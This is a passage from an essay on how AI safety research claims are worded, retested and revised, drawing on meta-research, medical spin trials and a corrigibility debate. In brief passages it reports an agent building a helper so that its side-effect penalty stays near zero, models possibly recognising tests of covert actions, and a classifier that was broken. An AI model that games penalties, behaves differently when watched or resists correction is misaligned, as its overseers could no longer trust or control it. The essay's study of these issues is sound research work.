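SafeLife still differs from the real world. Doing nothing is a sensible baseline there, but for a car on a motorway, doing nothing means a crash, and a penalty that compares every action with a crash gives little guidance. Stuart Armstrong pointed out another problem in 2019: a capable agent could build a helper to pursue the main goal while keeping its own abilities exactly as they would have been had it done nothing. Its penalty would then be close to zero, however much the helper changed the world. Neither the box game nor SafeLife could have revealed this loophole, because neither contains anything to build a helper from. For advanced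 systems, the objection narrows the claim to agents that can't delegate.

Work on the idea continues with language-model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines these penalties with conformal methods, which use past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. It offers formal guarantees for agents that take many actions in a row. Those guarantees need the same scrutiny as the shutdown proofs, starting with whether they require future cases to resemble past ones.

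### Spotting the helpful features in advance

Readers of the 2018 debate paper could already suspect that its result depended in large part on hidden information. Irving and colleagues explain that they had no AI systems more capable than people to test, so they used debaters who knew more than the judge in place of debaters who could think better. An explanation like this identifies the first thing to change in a harder test. If a paper doesn't include one, a reader can ask what makes the judge weaker than the debaters, and whether people will be weaker than the systems the paper is about for the same reason.

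A reader can next look for anything that the program supplies and nobody could fake or get wrong. The MNIST game had its pixels, the story debates had verified quotations, and the box game had a complete description of the grid. Authors can often remove such a feature without leaving the simple setting. When Irving and colleagues removed the rule about declaring a digit, the result fell from 88.9% to 74.4%. Someone testing a side-effect penalty could hide part of the grid, or give the agent a wrong prediction of what would happen if it did nothing.

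Task length matters too. A debate of six moves is short enough for a program to search far ahead, and a box game ends before the consequences of a push can spread. If accuracy in the MNIST game had fallen sharply when each program could simulate only ten continuations instead of 10,000, that would have been an early sign of the problem that Barnes and Christiano found with debaters of limited ability.

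The judge is the easiest part to vary. Researchers can use a weaker one, as Kenton and colleagues did in their training experiment, and report how quickly the result gets worse. They should also include a judge with no help and one with all the information, because a method that beats only a deliberately unreliable consultant may still leave people no better off than answering alone.

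## How common overclaiming is and how often claims are overturned

Most of the claims described so far are well known because somebody revised them, so they show how a claim can go wrong but not how often. A reader can judge from the papers themselves how often they overclaim, but finding out how often later work overturns their claims requires testing those claims again.

Overclaiming and being overturned don't always go together. Athalye and colleagues broke one image defence whose paper had reported its own test results without exaggeration. The title of the CoinRun paper went well beyond its evidence, but nobody has overturned its claim.

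### Scoring claims against their own papers

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure overclaiming automatically. They collected 872 papers submitted to the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions. Eight language models picked out the passages, tables and figures that supported each claim, then scored the claim from 0 (fully supported by the evidence) to 1 (clearly overstated). Each model scored the claim once based on the paper alone and again after reading each peer review. Reading the reviews raised the average score by only 0.028.

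To check the scores, two researchers rated 30 of the claims themselves. Their agreement with the models was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is reasonably good, but the sample is small. James and colleagues also picked the claims from across the full range of scores, which makes agreement easier because people are more likely to agree about extreme cases than typical ones.

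They also tested whether the method responds to wording. They took a paper about how a network's representations of sentences move towards a central point during training, and reworded one of its claims several ways while keeping the evidence the same. A version stating that the researchers "formally prove" the movement scored 0.85, because the paper contains experiments but no such proof. A version calling the movement "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1, and two versions in between scored 0.6 and 0.2. The method can therefore detect a large exaggeration, but few real abstracts claim a proof that doesn't exist.

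Across the whole data set, claims with higher scores contained more words such as "fully", "completely" and "guaranteed". Nanda et al. and Chughtai et al. used the same vocabulary for network explanations that later proved incomplete.

None of this gives a rate of overclaiming. James and colleagues plot the distribution of scores but don't state what share of claims they consider overstated. The score is continuous and has no natural cut-off, so any rate would depend on the cut-off chosen. The sample also includes only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score. This excludes papers that reviewers disagreed about, in some cases perhaps because the papers claimed too much.

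### Broad conclusions in explainable AI

Reviews by human readers do give percentages, though for a narrower field. Researchers in explainable AI develop tools that explain an AI system's output to its users, and they often test these tools in user studies. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, read 220 such studies published between 2012 and July 2022. In 150 of them (68.2%), they found at least one conclusion that went beyond the people tested. One example is "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations." This is a generic, meaning a general statement that doesn't specify a quantity, sample or conditions. Peters and Carman's narrower version begins "Participants preferred".

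The 68.2% includes every paper with at least one broad sentence, even if the paper stated its limits elsewhere, so it is not quite a rate of overclaiming. A broad conclusion can also be justified if the researchers tested a large and varied group of people.

Peters and Carman therefore checked whether broader conclusions came with larger samples. Among the 126 purely quantitative studies, they found no statistically significant link (p = 0.061), but the link became significant when they left out papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed (p = 0.027). The correlation hardly changed, from 0.17 to 0.21, so both results fit a weak link between sample size and breadth. Of the 150 papers with broad conclusions, 127 gave no reason for their sample size, which is better evidence of a problem.

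A follow-up, *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024), examined 206 user studies and found that most had tested only people from Western countries but drew more general conclusions. It started from the same literature search as the first review, so it identifies a further weakness in many of the same papers and doesn't independently confirm the 68.2%.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of these, 253 mentioned some form of human testing in the title or abstract. They removed 16 as off topic, read the remaining 237, and found that only 128 had tested their explanations on people.

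These 128 papers make up 0.7% of the whole collection but 54% of the papers that mentioned human testing. Neither percentage is the share of papers that make an untested claim about people. The 0.7% is out of every paper in the field, including some that use explanations to make scientific discoveries and don't need a user study. The 54% is out of papers that mentioned human testing, which are more likely than others to have done some.

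The 128 is also too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "evaluation" and "interview", but not "study", so it could miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study". Peters and Carman had already found 220 user studies in a search that ended in 2022, and *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* analyses 607. If all 607 belonged to the collection of 18,254, the share would be 3.3%. Suh and colleagues anticipated such errors and pointed out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at only 7%. The "fewer than 1%" in their title is probably wrong, though their broader point probably still holds.

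### What bold wording is worth

Authors might overclaim less if they were penalized for it. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) looked for such a penalty in 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025.

A bold abstract may simply describe a strong result. To separate strong wording from strong results, they had a language model extract each paper's methods, experiments and results. A model then wrote 30 new abstracts from these, each in the style of a different character, such as a sleep-deprived PhD student or a famous researcher. Another model compared the original abstract with each of the 30 and decided which made stronger claims. Since all the abstracts described the same work, the comparison depended on the wording.

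Qiu and colleagues converted these wins and losses into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. If two abstracts have strengths π₁ and π₂, the chance that the judge picks the first is

π₁ / (π₁ + π₂)

The boldness score is the natural logarithm of π. If one abstract scores a point higher than another, the judge should pick it as bolder about 73% of the time. Scores in the sample ran from −4.74 to 4.53. As a check, people with computer science degrees compared 69 pairs of abstracts, and their majority vote matched the model's choice in 88.4% of them.

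The boldness of an abstract had almost no correlation with review scores (−0.015). After publication, however, each additional point of boldness was associated with 24.5 more citations (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 37), compared with about 89 more for each additional point in the average review score. Bolder papers also got more attention in the news and on social media. An author who reads these figures would conclude that bold wording does no harm in review and may help afterwards.

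But the study is observational. Qiu and colleagues adjusted for review scores, subfield and year, but not for how well known the authors were. A famous team might write more boldly and also attract citations however it writes. Authors who have built something widely useful may also write boldly because they recognize its value before reviewers do. A better test would give readers the same paper with either a bold or a cautious abstract, assigned at random.

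The scale also ranks abstracts from cautious to bold without marking where the wording goes beyond the evidence, so a bold abstract isn't necessarily overclaiming. Qiu and colleagues had a model rate overclaiming directly, from 1 to 10, by comparing each abstract with the paper's methods and results. Each additional point was associated with 26 fewer citations, a result that was barely statistically significant. They consider this rating less reliable, partly because most papers scored 2 or 3. Still, the study gives clearer evidence of a citation reward for bold wording than for unsupported claims.

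Average boldness fell slightly between 2018 and 2022, then rose sharply after 2023, when AI writing tools were becoming common. Among submissions from 2024 and 2025, the estimated share of AI-written text was 20.9% in the boldest tenth of abstracts and 9.0% in the least bold tenth. The tool that produced these estimates gave figures near zero for even the boldest abstracts from before the rise, which suggests that it wasn't mistaking bold writing for AI writing. Qiu and colleagues conclude that AI tools caused most of the increase, which is plausible because two thirds of their 30 artificial writers produced bolder text than the human originals. But authors who want a bold abstract may also be more likely to ask an AI tool for one.

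### Audits that start from a full list

Researchers can find out how often claims are wrong by listing every claim of a certain kind and checking them all. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) came close to this, in a field far from AI safety, in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They looked for every paper that compared the speed of machine learning with that of standard numerical methods for solving equations that describe fluids. Of the 82 they found, 76 reported that machine learning did better.

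They then checked whether each comparison was fair. A standard method can run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer, so a fair test has to use an efficient standard method and compare it with machine learning at equal accuracy or equal running time. By these rules, 60 of the 76 papers (79%) had compared machine learning with a weak baseline. The CoinRun paper had a similar problem, since the choice of baseline largely determined the size of the improvement.

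A weak baseline doesn't prove that the conclusion is wrong. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the 60 comparisons with a stronger baseline. In seven, the standard method did better than machine learning. One 24-fold speedup, for example, became a tenfold slowdown. In the other three, machine learning kept a smaller advantage. One of these was a sevenfold speedup, where the original paper had reported up to a thousandfold.

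McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose well-known papers on simpler problems, so the rate of seven out of ten can't be assumed to hold for the whole field. They showed that at least seven of the 76 claims, or 9%, were wrong. If every claim with a weak or possibly weak baseline that they didn't re-run were also wrong, the total would be 59, or 78%. That range is wide, even though this is one of the more thorough audits in machine learning.

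The published papers are themselves a selective sample. McGreivy and Hakim examined 232 abstracts from the wider field that reported experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. They also took a random sample of 60 papers that used a method experts know to be slower than standard ones. Only 8% of those abstracts reported how the method's speed or computing requirements compared, whereas 80% of abstracts from the 76 papers that claimed an advantage did so. If researchers leave out comparisons that go badly, even an audit of every published claim will miss those results.

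### Counting results that other people can reproduce

Other audits test whether someone else can obtain the same result. *RECLAIM* (2026) reports that Raff earlier reproduced 162 of 255 machine learning papers (64%) without using the authors' code. *RECLAIM* gave similar work to AI agents. The strongest agent reproduced 41% of papers when the code, data and trained model were all available, and 12% when there was no code. Another agent did best without code, reproducing 15%.

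Replication rates partly depend on the skill of whoever attempts the replication. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that Faraday, an AI system, failed to replicate several results that its developers are confident were obtained rigorously. The paper therefore doesn't treat Faraday's failures as evidence against the original papers.

The choice of denominator can also reverse the impression a rate gives. In *PaperDoctor* (2026), an automated system tried to re-run experiments from papers given prominent places at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and from papers written by AI systems.

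| | Prominent ICML papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Planned re-runs | 167 | 86 |
| Re-runs that executed | 132 | 18 |
| Results that matched the paper | 19 | 13 |
| Matches, as a share of executed re-runs | 14% | 72% |
| Matches, as a share of planned re-runs | 11% | 15% |

The AI-written papers look five times as reliable if we count only the re-runs that executed, but the two groups are nearly equal if we count all planned re-runs. Most re-runs of the AI-written papers' experiments produced no number to check against the paper.

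People can disagree about whether even a careful replication succeeded. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies behind 274 claims from 164 papers. They found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, but the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 ways of defining success.

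Reproduction also can't detect some of the problems that have affected safety claims. Contrast-consistent search, the method for finding knowledge in a model, would have passed an audit that only re-ran the original experiment.

### No comparable count for safety research

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how many of a representative sample of AI safety claims survive a retest. The closest is a count from Athalye and colleagues, who retested nine image defences. It covers only one year of work in an area where attackers have had unusual success, so it can't be used to estimate how often claims about shutdown or side effects are overturned.

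*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such a check is 0% to 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field, which is a strong conclusion from ten papers that one person assessed. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second assessor, is under way.

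The measure also misses later replications, since authors can rarely cite a replication of their own result when they first publish it. Navaie's figure therefore shows only how seldom authors arrange an outside check before publication. In the same pilot, nine of the ten papers substantively discussed limitations or remaining risks. Many authors evidently admit limits somewhere in the paper, though some, like Eldan and Russinovich, leave them out of the abstract.

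Other evidence is anecdotal. zroe1, a user of the forum LessWrong, reported having trouble replicating several well-received safety papers, including one described as "mostly false". The post doesn't name the papers or give the number zroe1 tried to replicate. One commenter cautioned that many papers replicate only partly, and that whether this is a problem depends on what they claimed.

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* sets out plans for a team that would repeat safety experiments full time. Its author expects most papers to hold up with at most a couple of very minor issues. But the team would choose papers partly for "vulnerability", meaning that a result seems unlikely to replicate or generalise. This is a sensible use of limited money, since a retest is most useful where the outcome is in doubt, but it would probably make the team's failure rate higher than the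 rate for safety papers in general. The author recognises the danger and compares searching for bad papers to searching for haunted houses, where investigators will come back with convincing stories whether or not there are ghosts.

When a commenter asked for a real example, the author named Redwood's injury classifier, explaining that it was uncontroversial because the team had admitted that parts of its announcement were misleading. Lists of mistakes are therefore more likely to include papers whose teams admitted a mistake, and may omit those whose teams never corrected their announcements.

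### Why a collection of cases can't give a rate

The measured rate of revision depends heavily on which claims are counted, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 claims to have solved a safety problem in a simple setting. Others retest 100 of these, mostly ones that look important or doubtful, and revise 40. A later review covers 20 instructive cases, including 18 of the 40 revised claims.

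| Claims counted | Revised | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the review | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Claims that somebody retested | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| All published claims | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |

All three percentages are correct, but none is the share of claims that would need revising if somebody tested them all. The 90% mainly reflects which claims make an interesting review. The 40% is too high if the testers were good at picking out weak claims to test. The 4% comes from counting every untested claim as sound. If 10% of the 900 untested claims would also need revising, the true figure is 130 out of 1,000, or 13%. Without information about those 900, it could be from 4% to 94%.

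The rate of revision also depends on what counts as a revision. Suppose 100 claims are retested, and 30 are narrowed while 10 fail in their own setting. The same retests could then be reported as a rate of 40% or 10%. The age of the claims matters too, because critics have had little time to test a claim published last month. A fast-growing field always has many recent claims, so its record looks better than it is.

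Better data would start with a list of every paper from certain conferences and years that claims to solve a safety problem in a simple setting. Researchers would draw a random sample and, before running any tests, write down exactly what each paper claims and what would count as narrowing or breaking that claim. They would then test every claim in the sample, even those that look obviously sound, and publish all the outcomes. The tests should include a harder setting, since repeating the original experiment would miss most of the problems that people have found in safety claims.

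The sample wouldn't have to be very large. If 30 out of 100 randomly chosen claims needed revising, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 39%, which would rule out both the 4% and the 90% in the example. zroe1 estimates that a junior researcher can determine how solid a paper's results are in 10 to 25 hours, or 1,000 to 2,500 hours for 100 papers. This may be optimistic. According to the replication plan, computing alone would cost thousands of dollars for even a minimal replication of some papers. Experiments with human judges or large models would cost more.

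### The record of the cases so far

Of the sixteen claims or groups of claims in the table below, thirteen have been revised in some way. This 81% corresponds to the 90% in the invented example and isn't an estimate for safety research as a whole. The other columns are more informative. People outside the original team made the first revision in ten of the thirteen cases, so correction usually depended on outsiders taking an interest. In eleven cases, the first revision came in the same calendar year as the claim or the next one. The true delays may be longer, because a claim from 2023 can't yet have a delay of more than three years.

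| Claim | Year | Years to first revision | Outcome | Who revised or tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning is safely interruptible | 2016 | 1 | Narrowed: groups of agents need further conditions | El Mhamdi and colleagues |
| A robot that is uncertain what people want leaves its off switch alone | 2016 | 1 | Narrowed: the robot's model of people has to be right | Carey; Wängberg and colleagues |
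| Honesty is the best way to win a debate | 2018 | 2 | Narrowed: the proof assumes unlimited computing power | Barnes and Christiano, one of the original authors |
| Nine defences protect image classifiers | 2018 | 0 | Seven broken, one of them partly; two upheld | Athalye and colleagues |
| Attainable utility preservation limits side effects | 2019 | 0 | Narrowed for agents that can build helpers; upheld in a larger game | Armstrong; original authors, for the larger game |
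| Redwood's injury filter is highly reliable | 2022 | 0 | Broken | Original team |
| Contrast-consistent search finds what a model knows | 2022 | 1 | Reinterpreted | Levinstein and Herrmann; Farquhar and colleagues |
| Networks do modular addition with the Clock | 2023 | 0 | Narrowed, then disputed for the original kind of network | Zhong and colleagues; Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Networks combine shuffles by multiplying matrices | 2023 | 0 | Reinterpreted | Stander and colleagues |
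| Cosets completely explain how networks combine shuffles | 2023 | 1 | Upheld for single neurons, too strong for the whole network | Wu and colleagues |
| A model has forgotten Harry Potter | 2023 | 1 | Reinterpreted | Lynch and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than neurons | 2023 | 2 | Upheld, but not carried over to detection tasks | Google DeepMind; Kantamneni and colleagues |
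| Debate helps human judges more than consultancy | 2023 | None so far | Upheld | Khan and colleagues; Carro and colleagues |
| ACE solves goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun | 2023 | None so far | No published retest | Nobody |
| Training on written principles reduces covert actions | 2025 | 0 | Narrowed: models may have recognised the tests | Original team, in the same paper |
| An agent with five ranked goals is provably corrigible | 2025 | None so far | No published retest | Nobody, though Nayebi changed the wording |

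*Years are differences between calendar years, so 0 means the same year.*

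## How readers take the wording, and how to word a claim

Bold abstracts got more citations in the data that Qiu, Chen and Li collected, but a citation doesn't show what anyone believed about the result. Medical researchers have tested how wording affects readers' judgment by randomly assigning people to read one of two versions of the same abstract, then asking how good the treatment seems. There appears to be no such trial for AI safety papers, so the medical evidence is the closest guide to how readers react.

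### Spin in medical abstracts

In medical research, spin means reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) took published cancer trials whose abstracts drew favourable conclusions even though the treatment had no statistically significant effect on the primary outcome, the measure the trial was designed to test. They rewrote the abstracts without the spin, then gave 300 clinicians with research experience one abstract each. Half read an original and half a rewritten version.

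Readers of the original, spun abstracts rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). This is a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the reader of the spun abstract would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect. Spin also made readers 0.77 points more interested in the full paper, although they rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous.

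Some of this effect may come from content rather than wording, because the team also added or removed results for secondary outcomes. According to PLOS Blogs' *Bad and Good(-ish) News on the Abstract Spin Cycle*, the team removed "linguistic spin", such as calling results "excellent", from only 6 of 30 abstracts.

Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care doctors to read abstracts with either an accurate or an overstated conclusion. The abstracts were otherwise the same, and all gave the primary outcomes and their results. An overstated conclusion raised the rating of the treatment by only 0.07 points (−0.28 to 0.42), which is compatible with no effect. Doctors also rated the accurate conclusions almost a full point more valid than the overstated ones.

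The trial can't show whether figures protect readers from an overstated conclusion, because both groups had the figures. Testing that would take four versions of each abstract, pairing each kind of conclusion with figures and with no figures.

*The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026) retested the original question with ten abstracts about treatments for depression. The 91 people who read a spun version rated the treatment 0.53 points more effective than the 99 who read one without spin (−0.01 to 1.07). The team found no convincing evidence for or against an effect. The estimate is close to the one from 2014, so the result is consistent with a small effect that the trial was too small to confirm. The participants may also have been unusual, since recruiting them took 6,794 invitations.

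Spin had a larger effect on patients and carers. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, Boutron and colleagues showed them news stories about drug studies, and spin raised their ratings of the benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points, or roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. The stories may have contained stronger spin than the abstracts did, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Still, readers without research training would have learned about CoinRun from the press release or from Fortune.

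### Stated limits and missing limits

NeurIPS asks authors in its checklist to put important limitations beside their claims. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) tested a medical version of this advice in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*. They added one or two sentences beginning "This review is limited by" to 30 abstracts of systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials, and left the favourable conclusion that followed unchanged.

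The 150 clinicians who read the added sentences about weaknesses had an average confidence of 4.4 out of 10 in the results, compared with 4.6 for the 150 who didn't. The confidence interval for the difference rules out a fall of more than about 0.7 points. These expert readers had little confidence in either version, so they may have learned nothing new from the sentences. But the result is no evidence that listing weaknesses will correct a conclusion that is too broad.

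Readers also have to infer the scope of generic claims such as "debate helps judges". Clelland and Haigh, in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, describe earlier experiments about an imaginary animal, the lorch. People often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true when fewer than half of lorches had them, but people who were told only that sentence inferred that over 90% did. An author can therefore write "debate helps judges" in good faith after one experiment with short stories, and a reader can take it to cover almost every judge and question.

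Clelland and Haigh gave 101 adults 18 real health headlines, each in one of three versions. They asked, among other things, what percentage of the people in the headline would benefit:

| Version | Example | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Exercise helps teens quit smoking | 54.2% |
| Past tense | Exercise helped teens quit smoking | 55.0% |
| Qualified | Exercise helps some teens quit smoking | 50.0% |

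The word "some" lowered the estimate slightly, but the past tense made no significant difference. In earlier experiments that Clelland and Haigh summarise, readers noticed the past tense mainly when they could compare two versions side by side. They were also more sensitive to limits when a title combined several signals, such as the past tense and "under certain circumstances".

Authors may not notice the problem because they read generics more cautiously than their audience does. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) compared how scientists, laypeople and two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, rated scientific generics. Laypeople rated them as more generalisable and credible than most scientists did, and the language models rated them higher still.

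### When the reader is a language model

Language models also relay claims to readers, and can leave out the limits of those claims. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin‐Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all ten are old by late-2026 standards.

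Peters and Chin‐Yee also write that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to contain broad generalisations. This wording can make the result sound larger than it is, because the figure behind it is an odds ratio of 4.85, not a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of human summaries were too broad, for example, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of summaries, less than three times the human rate.

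More recent models have a related problem in that they can overstate how fully a cited paper answers a question. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers and had current systems search earlier work to see whether anyone had studied them. When the systems presented a cited paper as fully or almost fully answering the question, they were wrong in 34 of 43 cases, usually because the paper differed in several core parts, such as its setting, method or outcome. When they checked the papers separately, mostly with the full text, they rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions. A language model did the grading, so these figures depend partly on its judgement.

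Zyskind measured how much of a new question an old paper answers. Overstating this is a different error from dropping a paper's limits in a summary, and safety claims are exposed to both. For example, someone who asks whether goal misgeneralisation has been solved for warehouse robots might hear that the CoinRun paper comes close. Zyskind's results suggest asking the model, as a separate task, to compare the cited paper with the question part by part.

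People misreport sources too. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* says the 2014 cancer trial found that spin made the methods seem more rigorous, when the trial actually found that spin made them seem less rigorous.

### Two readings of a corrigibility abstract

Researchers in the same field can also take different claims from one abstract. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Koen Holtman constructs agents with six formal properties related to shutdown. The abstract informally defines a corrigible agent as one that will not resist when authorised people try to change its goals. It then describes a safety layer that adds corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", and a proof that the layer "works as intended in a large set of non-hostile universes".

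In a later online discussion, Alexander Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, objected that this was a very large claim. Turner took it as a promise about how deployed systems would behave, however intelligent they were, which would be a breakthrough if true. Turner had read about six pages and was criticising the abstract, not the paper's contribution.

Turner's best argument is that the abstract gives only the informal definition of "corrigible" and doesn't mention that the paper sometimes uses the word as shorthand for having six mathematical properties. A reader who relies on the informal definition will think that Holtman has proved something about resistance in general. Turner also wanted the paper to highlight its assumption that designers can reliably identify the event "someone is pressing the button" in the agent's model of the world. In his own work, he wrote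 POWER in capitals for the formal quantity and "power" for the ordinary idea, so that readers wouldn't confuse them.

Holtman replied that "works as intended" referred to specific formal properties, and that the phrase about non-hostile universes was a condition stated up front. Five of the six properties came from *Corrigibility*, the 2015 paper that introduced the term to the field, so it was reasonable to expect specialists to know them. Mathematicians routinely use the same word both informally and formally, and every theorem has conditions that don't fit in an abstract. Holtman had avoided the difficulty with the button by designing the agent to stop after any press, even one caused by a falling rock. Holtman thought readers disappointed by the paper were expecting a guarantee of perfect safety that nobody could provide.

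Holtman has the better case about the theorem, but Turner has the better case about the abstract. Turner later paraphrased the claim as "the layer significantly increases the probability that advanced agents won't resist", and Holtman agreed that this was the intended message. But a proof about a formal model can't establish that probability for real systems, and the abstract doesn't mention a probability. Part of the disagreement was therefore about a hope that the abstract didn't separate from its finding.

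Turner said that the wording of Holtman's abstract made him hesitate to read on, whereas the clinicians in the cancer trial were more interested in the full paper after reading an abstract with spin. Holtman then found that people in the field used "corrigibility" in many different ways, and he avoided the word as much as possible in his later papers.

### Underclaiming and redundant caution

A reader can also come away believing too little. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman warned that researchers trying to counter hype often exaggerate what AI systems can't do, for example by presenting the failures of an older, weaker model as limits of the best current ones. He argues that this damages the field's credibility and makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems. In safety research, understating what a system can do may be as harmful as overstating how well a safeguard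 works, because both make the system look safer than it is.

Authors can also be too cautious about their own results, and AI writing tools sometimes encourage this. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 language models revised 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. The models added no unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish the text. But when asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%. No other model retracted more than 1%.

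To check whether the caution was justified, Liao and colleagues had GPT-6-astra revise the paragraphs again to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and two PhD students compared a selection of its changes with the full papers. The students agreed that 18 of these changes were retractions. They judged 13 warranted and one unnecessary, and disagreed or were unsure about the other four. Most of the retracted claims were overstated or offered an explanation that the results didn't establish. None was a claim that both students considered supported.

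The added qualifications were less useful. The students examined 60, written by three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification is true but gives a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

AI reviewers rewarded qualifications. When another model cut them from the revised paragraphs, overall scores fell by 0.82 points out of 10 and soundness scores fell by 1.12, though part of this may reflect other content lost in the cuts. Human readers preferred less caution. Four PhD students rated the effort of reading GPT-6-astra's defensive paragraphs at 3.60 out of 7, compared with 2.55 for its polished ones. The authors also seemed less certain in the defensive version, at 3.38 out of 5 compared with 4.35. The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions,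 so the extra caution made reading harder without improving their measured understanding. Four readers are too few to generalise from, but choosing between drafts by AI review score risks adding sentences that people don't need.

A useful qualification states a fact about the experiment. For an agent trained to avoid vases, "the test layouts came from the same generator as the training layouts" shows that the result might fail on layouts from elsewhere. "Further work is needed to establish whether the method generalises" could appear in almost any paper, so authors can usually delete it.

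### A procedure for wording a claim

The following steps apply to a title, an abstract or a single sentence about a result.

1. Name the setting in the title or the first claim, for example "in CoinRun" or "in a one-round off-switch game".
2. Use the past tense for what happened in an experiment. A theorem can stay in the present tense, but it needs an "if".
3. Give the absolute score and the remaining failure rate, along with the score of a fair comparison.
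4. State the assumption most likely to fail, in the same sentence as the claim or the next one. For the 2016 off-switch result, this is that the robot's model of the person is correct.
5. Put hopes in a sentence of their own and call them hopes.

Experiments support some of these steps better than others:

| Step | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|
| Name the setting | Indirect: in Clelland and Haigh's headlines, an explicit limit ("some") slightly narrowed what readers inferred |
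| Use the past tense | Negative: the past tense alone made no significant difference |
| Give scores and failures | Indirect: an overstated conclusion had little effect on Shinohara and colleagues' readers, who all had the figures |
| State the weakest assumption | None in favour: Yavchitz and colleagues found no effect from a general limitations section |
| Separate hopes from findings | Partial: readers found accurate conclusions more valid, and spin raised clinicians' ratings slightly |

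None of these experiments used AI papers, so the case for the procedure rests largely on judgement. The past tense is still worth using because it is accurate and takes no extra effort, but an author can't rely on it to limit a claim. Naming the weakest assumption may work better than listing limitations because it changes the claim itself, though nobody seems to have tested this. Scores let people check whether a verb such as "solve" or "prevent" is justified, an advantage that doesn't depend on any reader experiment.

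### The CoinRun abstract, rewritten

The original title, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, could become *Collecting Misplaced Coins in CoinRun with One Human Choice Between Goals*. Using the figures that Armstrong and colleagues report, the abstract might read:

> Agents trained by trial and error can pursue the wrong goal in new situations. In the game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end often runs past it when it lies elsewhere. A trained agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and no reward, and the ACE algorithm produced two candidate goals. A person chose the correct one, and the agent trained further on levels with moved coins. In 50,000 new levels, it collected the coin 72% of the time. A standard agent without the extra training collected it 59% of the time, and one that always moved right, 56%. A version of ACE that pursued both goals,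 with no human choice, reached 65%. The method can find the intended goal only if that goal is among the candidates. We hope to extend it to other games and larger sets of candidates.

The new title names the game and drops "solving". It mentions only collected coins, because the scores measure only those. The original paper includes a level in which the ACE agent turns back for a coin that the standard agent ignores. That suggests the ACE agent was pursuing the coin, but the paper doesn't report how often it turned back.

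The first sentence still explains why the problem matters. The scores replace the verb "solve", and giving the 28% means readers don't have to do a subtraction that many would skip. With the score of the agent that always moves right, readers can allow for accidental successes without a ratio like "four-fold".

The abstract now mentions the human choice and gives the score without it, so readers can see how much that choice helped. It also mentions the extra training on levels with moved coins, which the original left out.

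Whole percentages are precise enough. With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels would shift a score of 72% by about 0.4 points in either direction, so the second decimal in "71.70%" is not meaningful. Retraining the agent might change the score by more, but the paper reports only one score for each agent.

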